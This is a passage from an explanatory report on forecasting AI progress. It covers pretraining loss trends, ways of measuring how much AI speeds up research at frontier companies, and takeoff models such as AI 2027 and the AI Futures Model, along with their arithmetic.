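### Delayed scaling or automated research

If the break is real, the least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Around March 2026, close to the break, it finished a model internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated improvements and its unused computing power in a few large training runs close together. Gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another run of the usual three to four months, and calls the catch-up explanation the null hypothesis to beat.

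The loss data also support it. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from 2026. OpenAI could therefore reach that level a year earlier by building a bigger model, but its next releases had higher losses. Part of the fall in 2026 only brought the loss back to GPT-4.5's level. A chart of the lowest loss reached so far, instead of the loss of each new model, would show a smaller change early in 2026 but would still show the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2.

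The other explanation is that AI systems had begun to speed up research into pretraining. The timing fits, because coding agents improved greatly in late 2025. But the loss series doesn't show who or what produced the improvements. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them, but that prediction doesn't show how much AI contributed to the fall that has already happened.

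Data from a second company helps to separate the explanations. If a delay at OpenAI caused the break, other developers should show none at the same time, whereas AI assistance should have produced one at every company with strong coding agents. Anthropic published its loss curve on December 4, 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may come from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

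That pattern suggests that delayed scaling explains a good part of OpenAI's break, since the company that had been stuck shows the larger change. Delayed scaling can't easily explain why Anthropic sped up as well. AI assistance might explain that, but so might larger training runs at both companies. The curves are also measured on different text, so their levels and slopes aren't directly comparable.

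### Why the indexes didn't bend

None of these causes explains why the ECI and the MCI kept to their trends. On December 5, three of METR's researchers proposed a reason in a research note. They had reviewed it less thoroughly than METR's usual reports, and it doesn't necessarily represent METR's view. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use output tokens, the fragments of text they write while working on a problem. Both indexes let models write flexibly before answering, so a model can score higher by making better use of a long chain of reasoning, even if its loss stays the same.

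Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ECI rises by 15 points a year. In 2025, one point comes from better pretraining and 14 from better use of output tokens. In 2026, seven come from pretraining and eight from output tokens. Pretraining contributes seven times as much in 2026 as in 2025, but the ECI rises by the same amount.

There is good evidence for part of this account. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss. Ivanov found the same thing in open-weight models, where the ECI at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would not have shown up in loss alone.

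The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that gains from output tokens happened to slow down at about the time that pretraining recovered, and by a similar amount, which kept the indexes on trend. The timing would be less surprising if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from work on output tokens to pretraining, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did. A fall in loss may also take time to affect the indexes, because developers have to learn how to post-train a stronger base model.

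Testing the same models with a fixed limit on output tokens would help to decide whether METR's researchers are right. Under a very low limit, a model has little room to reason, so its score should depend mostly on what it learned in pretraining. If they are right, scores under that limit should have stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then risen sharply in 2026.

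## Can progress be counted in research done?

AI progress comes out of research, so a forecaster could count either the effort that goes into research, such as researcher-years, or the results that come out, such as code, papers and proofs. These counts are appealing now that AI systems do part of the work, because a company can add up its agents' output every week, while a new model takes months to train and test. Converting either count into a pace of progress requires a model of how research works, because researcher-years and lines of code don't correspond to fixed amounts of progress.

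### Why ten times the people isn't ten times the speed

Ten people working for one year and one person working for ten years both supply ten researcher-years, but they won't get equally far. Some research steps must happen in order, because researchers need the result of one experiment to choose the next. The time these steps take is called serial time, and hiring more people doesn't shorten it. Bigger teams also spend more hours coordinating and are more likely to try the same idea twice.

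Economists summarise these losses in a parallelisation exponent, λ. Multiplying the number of researchers by n multiplies the speed of research by n^λ. With ten times as many researchers, research goes about five times as fast if λ is 0.7, but only twice as fast if λ is 0.3.

Making each person faster avoids this penalty. If everyone thought, read and typed ten times as fast, and their computers kept up, the research would go ten times as fast. To get the same speedup by hiring, a company would need about 27 times as many people if λ is 0.7, and more than 2,000 times as many if λ is 0.3. Forecasters therefore usually state labour uplift as a speed. In an analysis for METR, Kwa (2026) calls this "serial researcher uplift". Cotra pictures a tenfold uplift as a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's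 research that much.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All world-class |
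| Researcher-years (calculated) | about 16 | 4,000 | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that each run 50 times as fast as a person, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20-fold. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many researcher-years as NormalCorp, so even on this optimistic view, counting researcher-years overstates the gain more than a hundredfold.

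The staff numbers rise fivefold in one step and 50-fold in the other because Greenblatt and Lifland assume that λ falls from 0.7 to 0.3 as companies grow. In each step, the increase in headcount alone multiplies speed by about three.

They discuss several reasons why the steps might not match. A week is barely enough time to start a project, which hurts SlowCorp more than a one-year limit hurts NormalCorp. Companies may also have balanced their spending on staff and chips, so that losing labour does more harm than extra labour does good. Similarly, a wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but one with a hundred times the usual water gains little. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because compute used in machine learning research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet without the field hitting such a limit. That growth shows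 research can work with very different amounts of compute, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when labour grows 2,500-fold and compute stays fixed.

The thought experiment contains no data, and its tenfold figure is a guess about a hypothetical company. It is more useful as a test of consistency. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little needs to explain why returns to labour fall off just above the level human companies happen to have.

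### How much harder the next idea is

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of growth built around what economists now call an idea production function. In the notation of the compute-slowdown model, it is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × L^λ

The number of researchers, L, replaces experiment compute, so λ is now the parallelisation exponent. β is still the exponent for diminishing returns. If β were zero, a team of constant size would deliver the same percentage improvement every year. Jones rejected that case for the economy as a whole, because the number of scientists and engineers had grown several-fold since 1950 but economic growth had not sped up.

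Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors later measured the effect in individual industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In their best-known example, computer chips, doubling chip density at the familiar rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Each researcher-year therefore produced less than an eighteenth of the percentage improvement it once had.

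Suppose λ and β are both 1, and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1,000 researcher-years. The second then takes 2,000 and the third 4,000. More generally, when λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^β times as many researcher-years as the one before, so equal percentage increases in the total ever spent produce equal amounts of progress. This gives a theoretical basis for Davidson's choice to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. When λ is below 1, the forecaster also has to know how many people were working at the same time.

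To assess whether automated research could keep itself going, Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* similarly compares the growth rate of software efficiency with the growth rate of the research effort needed to sustain it. It finds that efficiency probably grows faster, which corresponds to a β below 1 in the example above. Better software then supplies more AI research effort than the next improvement requires. But Forethought measures effort by the number of human researchers, so Ho's objection that part of the credit belongs to hardware applies here too.

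To include experiments, forecasters replace L^λ with a mix of labour and experiment compute, E:

research input = L^a × E^(1−a)

Here L measures how fast researchers work, so a tenfold increase in L means they work ten times as fast. The labour exponent, a, sets how much that speed matters compared with chips. When a is 0.5, doubling either speed or chips raises the research input by 41%, and doubling both doubles it.

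### Code, papers and proofs

Companies find it easier to count output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

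AI seems to increase the number of finished products much less than the amount of code. *Where is the acceleration of science?*, a blog post from June 2026, describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI use raised the number of lines of code written more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases. The post also cites work by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham that found no explosion of new economics papers.

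Paper counts can understate or overstate progress. AI companies keep many of their best methods secret, so real progress can produce no papers, and a tool that makes writing easier can raise the count without any new findings. Proofs have the advantage that a computer can check whether they are correct, but a count gives the proof of a routine lemma the same weight as the proof of a famous conjecture. Mathematicians also don't need to train a model to test a proof, so a surge in proofs is weak evidence about research limited by access to chips.

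AI can also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic had put off such work because it wasn't worth years of anyone's time. Crediting Claude with four researcher-years of progress would therefore overstate what the company gained.

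An hour of an agent's work can't be counted as equal to an hour of a person's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but that didn't make the organisation effectively four times as large. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly too.

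An Anthropic project shows how loosely agent-hours correspond to human hours. Two researchers spent about a week on an AI safety problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between a low and a high reference score. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, which cost about $18,000. If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, the agents used ten times as many hours for about four times the gain. The last part of the gap may be harder to close, though, and the agents could work in parallel. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

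### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure automation more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The main result Anthropic reported was that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic defines AI-led work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. AI-led work is AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction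 and people only supervise. No category had reached AL5, but more than 90% of the work was at least at the level of collaboration between people and AI.

Converting a share of work into a speedup requires assumptions about how long the work takes. If the 26% once took 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, and everything else takes as long as before, researchers would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with the rest, or lower, since supervision takes time.

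The rise from 1% to 26% is also hard to interpret. If many tasks were just below the line between "collaboration" and "leading" in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all into "leading". Because Claude models did the grading, the index could also shift if a newer Claude graded differently, even if the work stayed the same.

METR has tried to measure how much work a fixed improvement takes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it used a speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible, and estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% speed-up. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500. Most of the time went into ideas that failed, which a count of successful changes would miss. About 70 of these 1% gains double the training speed, so if each took the same amount of work, a doubling would take about 1,100 hours, a little over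 half a working year.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised record from March 2026. The models became more expensive than people after spending between $0 and $3,300. A 1% gain in efficiency is a much better unit than a line of code, because it is proportional. METR stresses that the price is very uncertain, and gains on one small model may not carry over to frontier training.

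### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's analysis asks what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code says about the speed of its researchers. In the simplest version, research value depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, planning and writing. If researchers used to spend a share s of their time on coding, and AI speeds up nothing else, then

U = M^s

where U is the labour uplift and M is the multiple of code. Kwa puts s at 50%, roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable. That gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

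This formula assumes that extra code can replace other work to a moderate extent. Kwa tests other assumptions by varying the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low σ means extra code is of little use without more planning and analysis, while a high σ means researchers can solve many of their problems with code alone.

| σ | Implied speed-up of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
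|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The uplift hardly changes with how easily code can replace other work. If code can't replace other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so only an enormous speed-up could have produced eight times as much code. If code replaces other work easily, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The uplift's stability is partly luck, because the two effects almost cancel when M is near 7.4.

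At a σ of zero, every unit of code needs a matching unit of other work. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their other work, so code output could at most double. Kwa concludes that an eightfold rise rules out such a strict bottleneck.

That conclusion depends on researchers dividing their time in the way that most helps research. If they write code because it has become fun, or because managers count it, the eightfold rise is much weaker evidence of the code's value. Kwa acknowledges this but thinks the effect is secondary. The assumption looks like the weakest point in the argument, since the reasoning behind the whole table would fail without it.

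The average line of code may also contribute less to research than it used to. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In an early METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. If AI code were twice as long as it needed to be, and half of what it did had no research value, useful code would only have doubled, and the uplift would be 1.4.

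Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree. The simple estimate of 2.8 leaves out some factors that would raise it. For example, it would rise to 3.2 if AI also made the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times as fast.

### Asking researchers, and timing them

Companies can also ask their staff how much more they produce with AI. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought that well-informed employees who had thought about the question in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4.

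In an earlier Anthropic survey about Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in the discussion under Greenblatt's post, 16 people estimated gains ranging from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

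People have been wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. By then METR no longer trusted the method. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. AI probably helped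 those people and tasks the most. Other developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

METR thinks the true speed-up by early 2026 was probably larger than its figures. The old slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current models, but the developers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust self-reports that can't be checked.

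An AI judge can provide one such check by estimating how long a task would have taken without AI help. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) applied this method to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff and found time savings between about 1.5-fold and 13-fold. But the transcripts cover only tasks that people chose to give to Claude, and they include tasks people might never have done by hand. METR tried to address the second problem in a survey published in May 2026 by asking separately about speed and about the value of the work to the respondent's team.

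In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking many measures together, because no single one follows automation closely. These include staff surveys, randomised comparisons of people with and without AI, researcher headcount, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. They also suggest recording how researchers divide their time, which would directly help with Kwa's problem, since the rows of the table above imply that Anthropic's researchers spend anywhere from 17% to 83% of their time coding. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest companies could report it confidentially to governments or auditors.

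### From labour uplift to the pace of progress

Even a perfect measure of labour uplift would not measure the pace of progress, because labour is one input to better algorithms, which are themselves one input to effective compute. Cotra worked backwards through these steps from METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Suppose better software alone caused the doubling. Measure growth in orders of magnitude per year, and let m be the factor by which algorithmic progress has sped up. Then

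compute growth + m × algorithm growth = 2 × (compute growth + algorithm growth)

which gives

m = 2 + (compute growth ÷ algorithm growth)

m is 3 if compute and algorithms had been contributing equally, and 2.5 if algorithms had been contributing twice as much as compute. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

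To get from algorithms to labour, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the labour exponent is 0.5. With no extra experiment compute, labour uplift has to be m squared, or between 4 and 9.

Running the same arithmetic forwards shows how much an uplift shrinks on its way to total progress. This table assumes that compute and algorithms had been contributing equally, and leaves out diminishing returns:

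| Labour uplift | Speed of algorithmic progress | Total pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 9× | 3× | 2× |

This is why Lifland and colleagues stress that AI raising the overall pace of progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger deal than AI making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the table's assumptions, reaching that pace would require AI to make employees nearly six times as productive. The same difference explains how Anthropic could state in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall progress while its staff reported a fourfold gain in output.

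Diminishing returns raise the requirement further. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more uplift to hold the new pace. Suppose algorithms used to triple in efficiency each year, β is 0.7, and m is 2.5. The initial uplift is 2.5², or about 6. After three months, algorithms are 1.5 times as efficient as the old trend would have made them, so the research input has to be 1.5^0.7, or 1.33, times as large. Labour has to increase by the square of that factor, which raises the required uplift to about 11, and after six months it is about 20.

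Cotra's own figure is about 10, which she calls very uncertain. She notes that it is surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. The match offers limited reassurance, because such reports have been badly wrong before and the calculation is sensitive to the labour exponent. A threefold speed-up of algorithms requires a ninefold uplift at an exponent of 0.5, nearly 16-fold at 0.4, and a little over sevenfold at 0.55, the value Kwa takes from Greenblatt.

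Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter is harder to reconcile with an uplift of 10 in October. The estimate covers only help with code, and the models improved in between, but an uplift of 2.5 gives a total pace of only about 1.3. If both estimates are roughly right, labour uplift quadrupled in a few months. Otherwise the amount of code was a poor guide to the speed of research, or something other than AI labour caused more of Anthropic's acceleration than Cotra assumes.

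## How are years of progress converted back into dates?

To turn a progress multiplier into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how many years of progress away the milestone is and how the multiplier will change along the way, since each new generation of AI systems would probably speed up research further.

### Dividing by a changing pace

Forecasters often state the gap in human-only years, the time people would need to cross it without help from AI. To convert it, they cut the gap into small pieces, divide each piece by the multiplier at that point, and add up the results. If G is the whole gap, x the part already crossed and m(x) the multiplier at that point, then

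calendar time = ∫ dx / m(x), from x = 0 to x = G

Take a gap of 4 human-only years, with a multiplier that rises from 2 to 10 and grows by the same percentage with each bit of progress. Then m(x) = 2 × 5^(x/4), and the integral is

4 × (1/2 − 1/10) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.99

or about one calendar year. A constant multiplier of 2 would give two years, and a constant 10 would give five months.

The first half of the gap takes 69% of the time because the multiplier is still low, so errors in the early multiplier shift the date the most. Halving the starting multiplier to 1 adds about seven months, while halving the final one to 5 adds about four.

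The forecaster also has to decide what makes the multiplier rise. If it rises exponentially with calendar time instead of with progress, the same gap takes 4 × ln 5 ÷ (10 − 2), or about 0.8 years, because slow early progress no longer delays its rise.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland used this method in April 2025 for AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*. The forecast starts with a "superhuman coder", which does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder and is cheap enough to run in very large numbers. The scenario reaches this milestone in March 2027. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, followed by a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher. The last milestone is superintelligence in every cognitive task.

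Each human-only year assumes a fixed number of staff and a fixed supply of chips. The multiplier is the number of weeks of research without AI that would match one week with it. It covers software progress only, so it is larger than a multiplier for progress as a whole would be. Applying the formula to the median estimates nearly reproduces the simulation's results:

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years by the formula | Reported median |
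|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In total, progress that would take humans alone 118 years takes about ten months. The simulation's overall median is about a year, because the medians of separate steps don't add up exactly. The forecast describes the multiplier as rising "over time", but the reported medians fit a multiplier that rises with progress. If it rose with time, the last step would take 0.11 years.

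The multipliers are mostly judgement. To get the 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with an informal poll about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their compute. They adjusted the answers and guessed that people with a thirtieth of the compute would work at 22% of their usual rate. Researchers who think 30 times as fast on the same chips would then make progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for their higher quality, then roughly halved the result to 26 because copies share the same blind spots.

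For the superhuman coder, they listed specific savings, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs and stopping failed runs early. This gave a multiplier of 5.8, which they rounded down to 5. The same approach gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which they set aside because it felt too high. Since they found the researcher estimate 17 times too high, the approach is weak support for the coder estimate.

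The human-only estimates are weaker still. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of all the research ever done brings the same gain in AI research ability. They put the total at 10 years of work when AI matches the median researcher and 15 when it becomes a superhuman researcher, an increase by a factor of 1.5. The next step is twice as large by definition, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. That takes it from 15 years to about 34, which adds the 19 years shown in the table.

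If the first stretch took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19, and the step would take 11 calendar months instead of less than four. For the final step, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 to 1 million human-only years. The formula converts 1 million human-only years into about 1,700 calendar years, which helps explain why the forecast's interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

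Nobody can check these figures directly, because no company will spend 19 years on research without AI or new chips. The unit also loses its meaning if an AI system makes discoveries that people would never have made, because the multiplier is then infinite, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge.

A human-only year is also a much smaller unit than a year of progress at recent rates. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought very roughly estimate the distance from superhuman coder to superintelligence at ten years of recent progress, while AI 2027 puts it at 118 human-only years. The units differ because companies kept adding researchers and chips in recent years, whereas a fixed staff with fixed hardware would advance more and more slowly as the easy ideas ran out.

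### A feedback loop with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden's own simulation, published in August 2025, doesn't need an estimate for each milestone. It begins when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Compute then stays constant, while the supply of research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software. From an idea production function with labour and experiment compute as inputs, they derive a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

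next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The parameter p sets how quickly the pace changes, and is lower when extra researchers working in parallel add little. The model represents a limit on how good software can get by reducing r by the same amount with each doubling, until r reaches zero at the limit.

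| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months and had supplied half of all AI progress. At that pace, software alone would have needed six years to produce three years of total progress, so that much progress takes 24 doublings of software.

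With every parameter at its median, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The doubling time falls to just under ten days after eight doublings, then rises because r has dropped below 1. The 24th doubling takes about 25 days, and all 24 together take about ten months.

They then ran the simulation many times with parameters drawn from these ranges:

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
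|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Most of the acceleration in the median run comes from the initial speed-up, not the feedback. If that speed-up were 2 instead of 8, every step would take four times as long, and the run would last more than three years instead of ten months. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 as a cautious figure, below the 10 to 28 they got from surveys and a simple economic model.

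They reached their estimate of r through a long chain of adjustments. The best data, on computer vision, gave 1.4. They doubled this because better training makes models more capable as well as more efficient, and raised it to 4 for improvements after pretraining. They then cut it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because hardware would stay at the same scale, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen before the simulation starts. Without the first doubling, the chain would end below 1, and progress would slow from the outset. A separate check based only on efficiency gave between 1 and 2, but it left out the deductions for fixed hardware. The evidence doesn't really show whether the true value is above or below 1.

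The ceiling is an even rougher guess. They estimate that training the starting system would be 100 to a million times less efficient than human learning, and that better software could eventually make it 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient than human learning.

According to the paper's comparison, the simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median. In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, though this variant also uses more optimistic values for r and the ceiling.

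### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI 2027 team replaced its separate forecasts with one model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. It measures the distance in effective compute. At each step the model estimates how many experiments a company can run with its coders and chips, and how much the company learns from them given its research taste. The resulting gain in software efficiency and the growth in training compute raise effective compute, which improves the AI coders and researchers. This loop produces the progress multiplier, so nobody has to guess a separate one for each milestone.

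Rebuilding the model moved the median-parameter date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lower estimates of how much AI assistance would help before that point. The old timelines model assumed that a twofold boost to software research would double the growth of software efficiency for as long as the boost lasted, with no diminishing returns. It also had a bug in how the speed-up rose between the present and the superhuman coder. Slower growth in staff and compute and the treatment of experiment compute as a separate input each added a year, and revised parameters accounted for the rest.

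The model's forecast of what happens after full automation was also less certain. In the median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings got shorter in 38% of runs. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

Getting a date from the model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The team first estimated this by extrapolating METR's time horizon and guessing how long a horizon would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, fell from three years to one. At a constant four months per doubling, the lower requirement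 alone moves the date about six months earlier.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the three forecasters added two more ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals.

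Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. In surveys of Anthropic employees, estimated uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually strong new model. Starting from 4 at that rate, uplift would reach 20 in nine months.

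All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for confidence. But he had picked the inputs to all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have subconsciously chosen values that fit its existing views.

The team also measured progress against the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This conversion is easy to follow, but it assumes that progress stays at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, and that fraction soon changed.

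### The surprise of November 2026

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a multiplier that high by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

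At Kokotajlo's doubling time, a coding uplift of 2 in mid-August would reach only about 2.5 by mid-November. By Cotra's method, making progress 1.7 times as fast requires a labour uplift of nearly 6, and coding is only part of that labour. So either uplift was already much higher in August than Kokotajlo thought, or it grew much faster than he expected, or the model underestimated its effect on progress. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

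They published dates for a superhuman AI researcher from several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold multiplier in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
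| A simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, continued exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least reliable. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the filter discards more than 96% of the runs. The remaining runs tend to have parameters that make feedback strong, so they also predict very fast progress in 2027. If something outside the model caused the acceleration, the filter has kept the wrong runs. When Lifland and colleagues also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because this implied slower growth in the multiplier between May and November.

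The other methods mostly agree on the second half of 2027, but they aren't independent. Several use data from Anthropic, much of it self-reported, and any error in METR's assessment would affect more than one row. Several leave out further speed-ups from automation, which would make their dates too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down.

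### Does the acceleration sustain itself?

A forecaster who extrapolates a rising multiplier assumes that it will keep rising. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a model of when this would happen without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In the model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input. If the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even if outside inputs don't grow.

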